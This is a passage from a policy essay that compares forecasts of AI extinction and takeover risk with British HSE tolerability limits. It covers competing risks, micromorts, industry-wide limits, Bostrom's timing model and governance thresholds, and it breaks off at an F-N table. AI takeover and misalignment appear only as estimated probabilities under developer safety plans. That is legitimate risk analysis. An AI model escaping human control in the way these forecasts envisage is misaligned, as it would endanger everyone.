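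His numbers give a rough upper limit on the effect of these responses. If both premises are set to 100%, as if nothing could stop the systems once deployed, the total rises from 5% to 20%, or about 1 in 220 a year. The true effect is smaller, because Carlsmith also doubts those premises for other reasons, such as limits on what the systems could do.

The tournament's forecasters also considered human responses. The arguments for low risk that Hadshar collected from their teams include claims that governments will regulate AI successfully, that people will refuse to give it control of critical systems, and that humans will defend themselves. Other teams argued that regulation would fail and that efficiency would tempt people to hand over control, so the medians reflect both views.

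In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives separate forecasts for different levels of effort. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most demanding, and at 75% under Plan E, in which developers make almost no dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with a limited share of the company's computing power. Getting one figure to compare with a limit would require weighting each plan's risk by the chance that the world follows it. Using 75% alone would assume the worst response, and using 7% alone would assume precautions that developers may never take.

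Even the 7% is far above the tolerable limit. If half of people died in a takeover, as Greenblatt estimates elsewhere, each person's chance of dying would be 3.5%, which would have to be spread over about 350 years to stay within one in ten thousand a year. The gap between 7% and 75% matters more for ALARP, the duty to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An inspector applying that test needs to know how much risk a precaution removes, and can't work that out from a single forecast that already includes the response.

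The arrival forecasts depend on people's responses too. Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they published the forecast partly to argue for a pause. Suppose that, without a slowdown, the chance of arrival within a year is 50%, and that the risk of extinction given arrival is 5%. The risk for the year is then 2.5%. If there is a one in five chance that governments or companies slow down enough to prevent arrival that year, the risk falls to 2%. A slowdown moves the risk to later years, and reduces it only if developers use the extra time to make the systems safer.

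## Comparing the result with a person's other risks of death

If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a century, a person alive today has a less than 10% chance of dying that way, because they might die of something else first. Most adults will die of other causes long before the century is over.

### Dying of something else first

Medical researchers call different causes of death "competing risks" because a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that ignoring the other causes gives the probability of an event "in an ideal world" where those causes don't exist. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines the more useful figure, which is the chance that a person experiences the event by a given time without a competing event happening first.

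To calculate it for AI, take the AI risk in each future year, multiply it by the chance that the person is still alive to face it, and add up the results:

chance of dying from AI = S₀p₁ + S₁p₂ + S₂p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the AI risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. S₁ is the chance of surviving every cause of death, including AI, through the first year, and S₀ is 1 because the person is alive at the start. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, gives the continuous form of the same sum.

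A 10% risk over a century is 0.105% a year if the annual risk is constant. The Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, based on deaths from 2021 to 2023, give a man of 80 a 5.6% chance of dying within a year. The first year adds 0.105 percentage points to his chance of dying from AI. He has a 94% chance of reaching the second year, so that year adds 0.099 points. He has a 36% chance of reaching 90, so the year after that birthday adds 0.038 points. Over the rest of his life, the total is about 0.9%.

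For younger people, multiplying the yearly risk by the years they have left is accurate enough. Someone with 40 years left has about a 4% chance of dying from AI. Even a newborn boy has only about an 8% chance.

These totals assume that the danger is spread evenly over the century. If the whole 10% risk fell within the next ten years, a 60-year-old man would have more than a 9% chance of dying from it, because he will probably live through the decade. If it all fell after 2080, he would have almost no chance of dying from it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected most of the danger after 2050. Based on their timing, a 20-year-old man has about a 0.28% chance of dying in an AI extinction, and a 60-year-old man has about a 0.045% chance.

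The figure to compare with HSE's yearly limits is still 0.105%, however old the person is.

### The same risk at different ages

The yearly AI risk is the same for everyone, but other risks rise steeply with age. The micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is a convenient unit for comparing them. Ronald Howard proposed it in the 1970s. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, calculated that accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, or about one micromort per person per day.

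HSE's broadly acceptable limit is one micromort a year, and its intolerable limit is 100 a year, or roughly one every four days. A constant AI risk of 0.105% a year is 1,053 micromorts, or 2.9 a day. Spiegelhalter and Pearson put a general anaesthetic at ten micromorts, so the AI risk is about the same as the risk from two general anaesthetics a week.

The table compares that AI risk with UK death rates for 2021 to 2023. The last column shows the number of people still alive at the middle of each year.

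| Person | Chance of dying within a year from other causes | Micromorts a day from other causes | AI's share of the total yearly risk | Chance of ever dying from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 20 | 1 in 2,090 | 1.3 | 69% | 6.1% |
| Woman, 20 | 1 in 4,260 | 0.6 | 82% | 6.4% |
| Man, 40 | 1 in 580 | 4.7 | 38% | 4.1% |
| Woman, 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 51% | 4.5% |
| Man, 60 | 1 in 120 | 22 | 11% | 2.3% |
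| Woman, 60 | 1 in 190 | 14 | 17% | 2.6% |
| Man, 80 | 1 in 18 | 153 | 2% | 0.9% |
| Woman, 80 | 1 in 25 | 109 | 3% | 1.0% |

The AI risk equals the combined risk of death from all other causes at about age 34 for men and 40 for women. For a woman of 20, it is more than four times her risk of dying from anything else that year, while for a man of 80 it adds little to his total risk.

AI risk is largest relative to other risks for children, who rarely die. A ten-year-old boy has a yearly risk of 59 micromorts, so an AI risk of 0.105% would be about 18 times all his other risks combined. The superforecasters' average annual risk to 2100, about 1 in 20,500, is in HSE's tolerable band, but it would raise his yearly risk by more than 80%. The limit above which HSE considers a risk intolerable is higher than the total risk from other causes for boys aged four to eleven.

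HSE's limits have also become larger relative to young adults' risk of death, which has fallen since 1992. A hazard at the intolerable limit would have raised a 20-year-old man's yearly risk by about 11% in 1992, and would raise it by 21% today. A 40-year-old man's yearly risk, which HSE put at around 1 in 600 in 1992, is about the same now.

Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, according to TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation. In a population of roughly 68 million, the risk was about 1 in 44,000, or 23 micromorts a year. The intolerable limit equalled the road risk when HSE set it, but is now more than four times as high. An annual AI risk of 0.105% would be over 45 times the road risk.

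An average over all ages can hide these differences, because very few people have a risk close to it. The Office for National Statistics' *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (2026) give an age-adjusted death rate of 914.6 per 100,000 people in 2025, or about 25 micromorts a day. The AI risk would add nearly an eighth to that.

Life tables of this kind apply today's death rates to people's whole future lives, as the Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* (2025) point out, so they don't allow for mortality to improve or worsen. If medicine improves and the AI risk stays the same, AI will account for a larger share of deaths than the table suggests.

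### A calculation about dying young

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, a 23-year-old man in the UK, worked out his chance of dying from AI within thirty years. He took the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AGI would arrive and multiplied the probability for each year by 7.9%, the risk of existential catastrophe given AGI implied by Carlsmith's original premises. He then compared the total with UK mortality tables.

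He found a 3.7% chance of dying from AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from what he called natural causes, though that figure included accidents and every other recorded cause. AI therefore accounted for 3.7 of 9 percentage points, or 41% of his total risk of death in that period. He argued that no single ordinary cause makes up more than about a quarter of deaths, so AI was the most likely cause of his death if he died young.

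One reader found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The column for ordinary deaths allowed for the chance that the writer had already died, but the column for AI did not, so it counted some deaths from AI in futures where he was already dead. The writer replied that he had copied the yearly probabilities from Cotra's spreadsheet and that the difference was small. It is small for someone his age. Even if every AI death came at the end of the thirty years, the correction would lower his risk of death from AI only from 3.7% to 3.5%, and AI's share of his total risk from 41% to 40%.

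Leaving out other causes of death would seriously overstate an old man's risk of dying from AI. At a constant AI risk of 0.105% a year, a man of 80 would appear to have a 3.1% chance of dying that way within thirty years, when the correct figure is about 0.9%.

The same reader's second and more important objection was that a man of 23 is unlikely to die within thirty years, and if he does, it will probably not be from Alzheimer's disease, so causes that can kill at any age make up a larger share of deaths in that period. A similar calculation would rank buses above Alzheimer's, which would be a poor reason to worry more about buses. The reader thought the 41% would be the right guide only for someone who valued his life until 2052 but not afterwards.

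The effect is easy to see with a constant AI risk of 0.105% a year and current death rates for a man of 23:

| Period | AI's share of his possible deaths |
|---|---|
| The next year | 64% |
| The next 30 years | 38% |
| The rest of his life | 6% |

The danger is the same in all three rows. AI's share falls because a longer period includes more of the deaths that come with old age.

The writer had already warned that looking only at early deaths inflated his result. In reply, he agreed that the calculation gave no one a selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person can barely change the risk. But he defended giving early deaths more weight. Someone who avoids dying of Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas someone his age who avoids being hit by a bus probably has another 60 years to live. He also said that he chose the comparison for its emotional force, to show that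 AI threatens people alive today as well as future generations.

The comparison with HSE's limits uses only the 3.7%, not the share of early deaths. Spread evenly over thirty years, 3.7% is about 0.126% a year, or 1 in 800, which is more than twelve times the intolerable limit. The mistake in the spreadsheet does not affect this calculation, because an AI column that ignores other causes gives the chance that the catastrophe happens by 2052, which is the correct input for the annualising formula.

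The 1 in 800 figure depends on everyone dying in Carlsmith's catastrophe. If half of humanity survived, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,600.

Some of the inputs are now out of date. Carlsmith had already more than doubled his overall estimate by the time the calculation appeared. The AGI arrival dates are harder to judge because other forecasts disagree. The writer's figures imply about a 47% chance that AGI arrives by 2052 (3.7% divided by 7.9%). Experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply a similar chance, about 40% by 2050. But the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028. Multiplying that by 7.9% gives a risk of about 3–5% in a single year, about as much as the writer expected over thirty years.

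The mortality figures have barely changed. In the tables for 2021 to 2023, a 23-year-old man has a 5.2% chance of dying within 30 years.

The writer thought the AI figure was too low. He guessed that there was a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI is built, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Those estimates alone give a 12.5% chance of catastrophe by 2040, more than twice his chance of dying from anything else by 2052. He also expected the conditional risk to be higher if AGI came early, because researchers would have less time to make it safe.

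He had left out other catastrophes too. Another reader supposed that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia has a 0.39% chance of happening each year, and that a British person would have a 50% chance of dying in it. Over thirty years this gives a risk of about 5.7%, which is higher than the risk from AI and higher than the risk from all ordinary causes combined. Including it would cut AI's share of early deaths to about 25%. The writer conceded that he had relied too much on estimates of extinction, since a war that kills half the population is also a large risk to each person. The reader acknowledged that others had made much lower estimates of nuclear risk, so AI may still be the larger risk of the two. But ordinary mortality tables don't include all of a person's other risks.

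### Comparing recorded deaths with forecasts

Some readers objected to comparing the AI figure with mortality tables, because the tables count people who have died, while the AI figure is a prediction of something that has never happened. One reader pointed out that if the AI figure of 3.7% could be ten times too high or too low, AI's share of early deaths could be anywhere from about 7% to 87%.

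The writer answered that mortality tables are also forecasts when people use them to predict the next thirty years, because they assume no new pandemics, wars or medical breakthroughs. An uncertain probability is still the best available one unless there is reason to think it is wrong in a particular direction. This is a fair defence of making the comparison, but it gives only weak support to the exact result, because the AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while a young man's ordinary risk of death is unlikely to be.

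In 2016, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, made a similar comparison, reporting that the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the group had taken a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Stern had only assumed that figure to discuss how much weight to give future generations. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, a critic noticed the error, and both the group and the magazine issued corrections.

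A 10% risk over a century is about 0.105% a year, almost the same as Stern's 0.1%, so the 2016 calculation would work equally well for AI today. The yearly risk is about ten times the American road risk used in that comparison, which was 1 in 9,395 a year. Unlike Stern's figure, some AI figures, such as Ord's 10%, were offered as actual estimates, so they can legitimately be compared with road deaths, though they are much less certain.

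### Years of life lost

Counting deaths gives equal weight to losing sixty years of life and losing six. In an appendix to its 1992 document, HSE suggested a way to correct for this when comparing accidents with radiation. It estimated that a typical accidental death shortens life by about 35 years, while a death from radiation-induced cancer shortens it by about 15, because the cancer usually kills people between the ages of 60 and 80. A cancer death therefore counts as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental death.

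HSE also considered discounting the later death as an economist would discount a later cost. At 3% a year over the 20-year difference, the weight would be 0.55. HSE thought the simple ratio was probably less open to argument.

Extinction would kill people of every age at once, so each person would lose the remaining life expectancy for their age, not counting any years AI might have added. The third column divides those years by 35, following HSE's method. The last column shows how much a constant AI risk of 0.105% a year would reduce a man's life expectancy.

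| Man's age | Average years left | Weight compared with HSE's accidental death | Loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 | 1.7 | 1.9 years |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 | 11 months |
| 60 | 23 | 0.6 | 4 months |
| 80 | 8 | 0.2 | 18 days |

Weighting the 0.105% in this way gives about 0.18% for a man of 20 and 0.025% for a man of 80. Both are still above the intolerable limit, so the weighting does not change the band for a 10% forecast. It could change the band for forecasts close to the limit. However, HSE proposed the weights for comparing different causes of death, and its limits do not vary with age. Under its equity principle, a man of 80 has the same right to protection as a man of 20.

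Using life expectancy also avoids the objection to the dying-young calculation, because it counts the years after 2052 as well as those before. A 3.7% chance of dying from AI between 23 and 53 would reduce a man's remaining life expectancy of 56 years by between one and two years. That is a substantial loss, but it gives a very different impression from the 41% figure.

Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Understanding uncertainty*, defines a microlife as half an hour of life expectancy, roughly what a 30-year-old man loses on average by smoking two cigarettes. For a man of that age, each day's 2.9 micromorts reduce life expectancy by about two and a half microlives, the equivalent of smoking five cigarettes.

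Spiegelhalter cautions that life expectancy is a poor way to describe sudden dangers. Smoking five cigarettes a day does gradual damage, and the risk builds up over the years. Someone who survives a day of sudden danger, the kind measured in micromorts, has lost nothing, and the risk does not carry over to the next day. The loss of about 75 minutes a day from AI is therefore only an average, since a man of 30 would lose either nothing or all of the fifty years he had left.

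## Whether limits written for industrial plants can be applied to AI

HSE wrote its limits for plants with a boundary fence, one operator, and parts whose failures engineers can count. But several companies in different countries build similar AI systems, and nobody has a record of how often such systems kill large numbers of people. Only some of these differences change the result of the comparison.

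### One plant or a whole industry

The intolerable limit of one in ten thousand a year applies to a single large plant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British nuclear limits per "plant-year". Forecasts of AI catastrophe, however, cover every developer in the world. If five developers each cause a fifth of the risk, then on a strict reading the limit applies to each developer's fifth of the forecast.

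| Forecast | Yearly risk from the whole industry | Yearly risk from one of five equal developers | Band for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, extinction | At least 1 in 95 | At least 1 in 475 | Still above the intolerable limit |
| Tournament experts, extinction | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 13,000 | Falls into the tolerable band |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | At least 1 in 7,000 | At least 1 in 35,000 | Falls into the tolerable band, at the minimum |
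| Superforecasters, extinction | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 102,000 | Still tolerable |
| Sceptical group, extinction or collapse | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 320,000 | Still tolerable |

Dividing the risk equally among developers doesn't change the band for the highest or lowest forecast. Reducing each developer's share of Hubinger's figure to the intolerable limit would take about 105 developers, and making each share of the sceptical group's figure broadly acceptable would take 16. Only forecasts between one and five times the intolerable limit move into the tolerable band. Equal shares are also unrealistic, because the developer with the most capable systems or the weakest precautions may cause most of the danger.

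A more serious problem is that few people live beside five hazardous plants, whereas everyone is exposed to all five developers. If each developer imposed exactly the maximum risk allowed, every person on Earth would face a combined risk of death of 1 in 2,000 a year.

HSE considered the same problem for nuclear power. Any reactor in a national programme could cause a major accident, so in 1992 it wrote that "the greater risk attaching to the whole family of plants" also matters. Its 1988 document had suggested a limit for a whole programme of reactors. The 1992 version instead limited the risk of a major accident at each plant, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and competing companies would probably propose stations one at a time. HSE still thought there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but it couldn't say what that number was.

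Koessler and colleagues suggest reconciling the two readings by making a limit stricter the less of the total risk it covers. The FAA replaced three separate launch limits of 30 in a million, for public casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast, with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same in total. By that reasoning, if the limit for the whole AI industry were one in 10,000 a year, the limit for each of five developers would be one in 50,000. Dividing both the risk and the limit by five puts every forecast back in its original band.

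For one of its limits on large accidents, HSE counts all the chemical units that a company controls at one location as a single activity, and it treats an entire cross-country pipeline the same way. The closest equivalent in AI is everything one developer runs. If each model counted separately, a company could meet any limit by spreading its risk over enough models.

A person who wants to know how likely AI is to kill them needs the total risk from the whole industry. A regulator deciding whether to license one developer needs that developer's share of the risk, but also a limit set with the other developers' risk in mind.

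### If a rival would build it anyway

A developer may agree that the total risk is too high and still deny responsibility for it. If it stopped, its rivals might build the same systems at about the same time, so it may argue that it should answer only for the risk it adds. A commenter on the forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* says that if a single laboratory didn't build AGI, others probably would, and that it has little power to pause the field unless it coordinates with all of them.

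Suppose the industry's risk is 0.105% a year, and each of five developers is right that its own withdrawal would leave that figure unchanged. Each developer's added risk is then zero, so a regulator that looked only at added risk would approve all five, even though everyone would still bear the 0.105% risk.

Koessler and colleagues point out that this way of counting may also make the danger worse, since each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They do think added risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger. Criminals already carry out cyberattacks, for example, so the relevant figure is the increase that AI causes. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But AI systems that escape human control would be a new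 danger, with no earlier level to subtract.

The result also depends on which baseline a new model is compared with. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn of a slippery slope if developers compare each new model only with models already available. If every release may be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can grow more than tenfold over 25 releases, even though each one passes the test. They are especially concerned about models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have copied.

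In 1992 the British regulator HSE noted that some French reactors, which it couldn't control, could in principle cause an accident that affected southern Britain. It couldn't include them in its calculations, and treated their risk as an existing one that the country in effect accepted. British reactors still had to meet British limits. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because closing a British reactor removes its risk whatever France does, while a rival may take the place of an AI developer that stops.

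A careful developer has a better argument. Suppose its system has a 2% chance of causing extinction, and a rival's system, which would otherwise come first, has a 5% chance. If the careful developer wins the race without speeding it up, it lowers the risk by three percentage points. That is a good reason to prefer it to the rival, but it doesn't make the remaining 2% tolerable. A government or group of governments with authority over both developers could refuse both.

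### Judgements in place of failure rates

To estimate the risk from a chemical or nuclear plant, engineers collect failure rates for its components and work out what each important failure would release. They then calculate how the release would affect a person at a particular spot, allowing for the weather and whether the person is indoors, and add up the chances of harm. ONR wants assessors to compare the limits with a best estimate from this kind of analysis, whereas most AI forecasts are answers to a survey question.

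HSE's figures also involved judgement. In 1988 it put the chance that plant failure would cause an uncontrolled release at about one in a million a year, then allowed for up to one in 100,000 because it couldn't quantify human error and some other factors. In its 1992 document, HSE listed the estimated chances of various major accidents in Britain and admitted that some were "no more than a complex set of expert judgements".

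This admission makes the difference between the two kinds of estimate smaller but doesn't remove it. HSE's experts could start from evidence such as the known failure rates of engineering components, and HSE concluded that good design could keep the effect of what they hadn't quantified below a factor of ten. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 180, which is more than the width of the tolerable band.

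Under HSE's 2001 scheme, however, a hazard of uncertain likelihood is still subject to control. When the likelihood is hard to estimate, HSE relies on experience with similar hazards and gives more weight to the consequences, particularly if they are serious or irreversible. When the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences.

Taken literally, that last step could forbid any AI research that someone can connect to extinction through a chain of events that are merely possible. HSE reports the criticism that limits based on unrealistic worst cases exaggerate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. HSE's procedure is a good reason to reject the claim that an unmeasured risk can be ignored, but it doesn't provide a number to compare with a limit.

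Writers on AI tend to want more caution than ONR does when comparing a risk estimate with a limit. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety below the point where harm becomes severe. For studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, they suggest that developers could compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold, instead of the average. This could change whether the superforecasters' extinction forecast counts as tolerable. Its best estimate does, but if the true figure could be three times higher, the upper end is about 1 in 6,800 a year, which is above the intolerable limit.

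ONR's instruction is better for these limits because HSE derived them from actual death rates. A developer choosing its own precautions has more reason to use the upper end, because an underestimate could kill people, while an overestimate would usually waste money or time.

Estimates based on judgement are also easier to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and that a subjective process lets them do so plausibly. One remedy is to split a forecast into steps and give each step to a different assessor, so that no assessor controls the total. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much AI helps an attacker to think of a plan, acquire a pathogen, grow it, prepare it and release it. Regulators could also check a company's estimates or make their own.

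Uncertainty matters more when a forecast is close to the limit. Hubinger's forecast would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the true risk to be tolerable. The superforecasters' band is much less certain, because the risk would be intolerable if it were only about twice their figure.

### Guidelines and exceptions

HSE treats its limits as guidelines that "rarely bite", so a developer could conclude that they have no authority over a technology HSE never considered. HSE also acknowledged in its 1992 document that industries may need different limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

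But the only reason the limits rarely constrain industries is that most are already far safer than the limits require, so a hazard that exceeds them tenfold is highly unusual and deserves a closer look. HSE can also use its flexibility to be stricter with operators, as it did with new nuclear stations. It wrote that for the more serious risks there is a basic standard employers must meet "at all costs", even if that puts them out of business. The 2001 document says regulators can in principle apply the three bands to all hazards, though it gives numbers only for risks of death.

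HSE has rarely had to treat an activity as intolerable. Its examples include the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, and the use of raw lead glazes in pottery. It considers a ban when a risk is very high and it can't be confident that any control measure would work in practice. When a hazard is already widespread, such as asbestos in buildings, a ban isn't enough because someone still has to deal with what is already there. Dangerous AI models with public weights would raise the same problem.

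The 2001 document also says that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". Some AI developers and their supporters make the related argument that the United States must move fast to stay ahead of China. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reply in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that nuclear engineers set strict limits during an actual arms race. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. He recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, the same as HSE's limit for the public.

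Starr's lower target was one in 100 million a year, a hundred times stricter than HSE's. He set it at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. By that standard, even the lowest estimate on Hadshar's list, a 0.0005% chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, is about five times too high if the catastrophe kills everyone.

### Lives saved and lives risked

According to HSE, people tolerate risks in return for benefits such as employment, cheaper production, convenience and basic services like electricity and water. If an activity's risk is above the intolerable limit, these benefits can't justify it unless there are exceptional reasons, so the operator must reduce the risk or stop the activity.

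The most obvious exceptional reason would be that AI saves more lives than it endangers. HSE gives a similar example, electricity, which kills some people every year and saves many more. But HSE used it to explain why people accept risks of around one in a million a year, and didn't suggest that saving lives elsewhere would justify a risk hundreds of times higher.

Even so, the number of lives AI would have to save can be calculated. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The next table multiplies each yearly extinction risk by the world's eight billion people and compares the result with those deaths.

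| Yearly risk of extinction | Average deaths a year | Share of today's deaths that AI would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (broadly acceptable limit) | 8,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 20,500 (superforecasters) | 390,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 (intolerable limit) | 800,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 950 (10% over a century) | 8.4 million | 14% |
| 1 in 95 (Hubinger) | 84 million | 136% |

At the superforecasters' figure, AI could offset the deaths it is expected to cause through moderate improvements in medicine and road safety. At the figure in the last row, it couldn't offset them within the year even by preventing every death that would otherwise occur. The case for taking such a risk has to rest on much longer lives in the future.

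Bostrom (2026) makes that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which the player could decline to play and stay alive.

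His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If its launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%. Taken as the risk of a single year, that is more than 3,000 times the intolerable limit.

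The model allows such a high risk because it treats 1,400 years of life as certain if the catastrophe doesn't happen. But if success had only a 1% chance of bringing such long lives and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the acceptable risk would still be about 25%. With a 0.1% chance, it would be about 3%. The model therefore gives a limit close to HSE's only for someone who is nearly certain that such long lives are impossible.

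The simple model also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk while people continue to die of other causes. For many of his settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. With a 10% risk of failure today, waiting a year is worthwhile under the model's assumptions if it lowers the risk below about 7.8%. A developer that could achieve this reduction would be wrong to launch without waiting, both by Bostrom's calculation and under ALARP.

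The surgery comparison leaves out consent, because a patient decides about their own operation while a developer would decide for everyone. People's interests also differ. If success added 20 years to every life, a man of 80 with eight years left would gain on average from a launch if the risk was below 71%, but a man of 20 with 59 years left would gain only if it was below 25%. At a risk of 50%, the younger man would lose years on average while the older man gained them. HSE's equity principle exists to prevent that kind of trade, whatever the average gain.

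Age doesn't determine what people would choose, either. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. He is 58, so successful early development of superintelligence might add a great deal to his life, yet he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In an introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other factors. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and including them would make delay more attractive if delay lowered the risk. The 62 million deaths each year are a real reason not to wait, so one critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper went too far in thinking the calculation assumed away so many moral and practical problems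 that it had almost no relevance for policy.

HSE allows some activities above the limit to save lives. For example, the emergency services may have to enter the intolerable region briefly during a rescue. But a rescue has a known victim and a likely benefit, and its danger falls mainly on people who chose the work. A developer who used possible cures to justify exceeding the limit would have to show that its system was likely to deliver them, that no safer route to them existed, and that it had authority to take the risk for everyone else. HSE didn't claim that authority even for itself, and left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks.

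### Numerical limits in AI governance

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI. A compute threshold depends on how much calculation goes into training a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on the likelihood and severity of harm. HSE's limits are risk thresholds. Of the three kinds, risk thresholds most directly measure what society cares about, but current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

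Suppose a company wants its models to add no more than one in a million to anyone's yearly risk of death from biological attacks. If a typical attack would kill 8 million people, or one person in a thousand, the company must keep the added chance of such an attack below one in a thousand a year. It would then estimate how capable a model must be to raise the chance by that much, and require stronger safeguards before any model reached that level. An error in the estimates would make the capability threshold too high or too low, but the company would at least have to state the risk it was willing to impose before it knew how its next model performed.

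A yearly limit may also miss slow dangers. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month period suits a company's business cycle, but someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. An assessment would have to count the later deaths that releasing a model this year makes possible, as HSE does with cancers that appear decades after exposure to radiation.

Limits written for other industries may not suit AI. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, apparently because other regulators did. AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry, so a limit for it may need its own analysis of costs and benefits. As a shortcut, maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit for each death it risks, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much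 of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it.

Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon and don't offer definitive likelihoods. Their definition of intolerable risk includes large-scale discrimination, economic loss and damage to social norms. A limit on deaths doesn't cover these harms, so an AI system could meet HSE's limits and still pose a risk they consider intolerable.

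Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with who sets the limit. They object that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to elected bodies, and cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. They want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet established safety standards. They also regard existential risk from AI as speculative, and think companies use it as an excuse to weaken those standards. Their argument therefore supports applying nuclear safety limits to AI, but not the forecasts of AI catastrophe that others might compare with those limits.

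None of the AI laws or company frameworks that these papers describe sets a yearly limit on a person's risk of death. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify the general-purpose models that need the most scrutiny, and calls for precautions in proportion to the severity and probability of harm. For high-risk systems, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical limit. The papers don't cover every law in force in late 2026, so there may be an exception.

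At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could have used estimates of risk to do so, but the frameworks they have published since rely mainly on capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in the making of biological weapons, because they describe a real concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce a rule consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that general standards offer little help and that most AI-specific ones were written for narrower systems.

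*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 8% for how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. The developer had described dangerous capabilities but never said how much risk it would accept. The review recommended that the developer state a maximum for each type of danger, ideally as a probability and a measure of harm such as lives lost.

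## Limits for accidents that kill many people at once

If each of the world's eight billion people bears an individual risk of one in ten thousand a year, an average of 800,000 people die each year. A hazard could produce that average by killing about 800,000 scattered people every year, or by having a one in ten thousand chance each year of killing everyone. By 2100, the first hazard would have killed about 59 million people, while the second would probably have killed nobody but would have had a 0.74% chance of killing everyone.

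Two hazards can pose the same risk to each person even if only one of them could kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk would then permit both or neither. Regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people.

In 1992 HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a chemical site, at a spot where a resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who shops there for an hour a week faces a risk of about 1 in 17 million a year. But the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. HSE thought people take such an accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths partly because it disrupts the area, spreads fear and raises questions about who was responsible.

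### The curve of frequency against deaths

Engineers show societal risk on an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has three possible accidents:

| Deaths in the accident | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of an accident at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 900 years |
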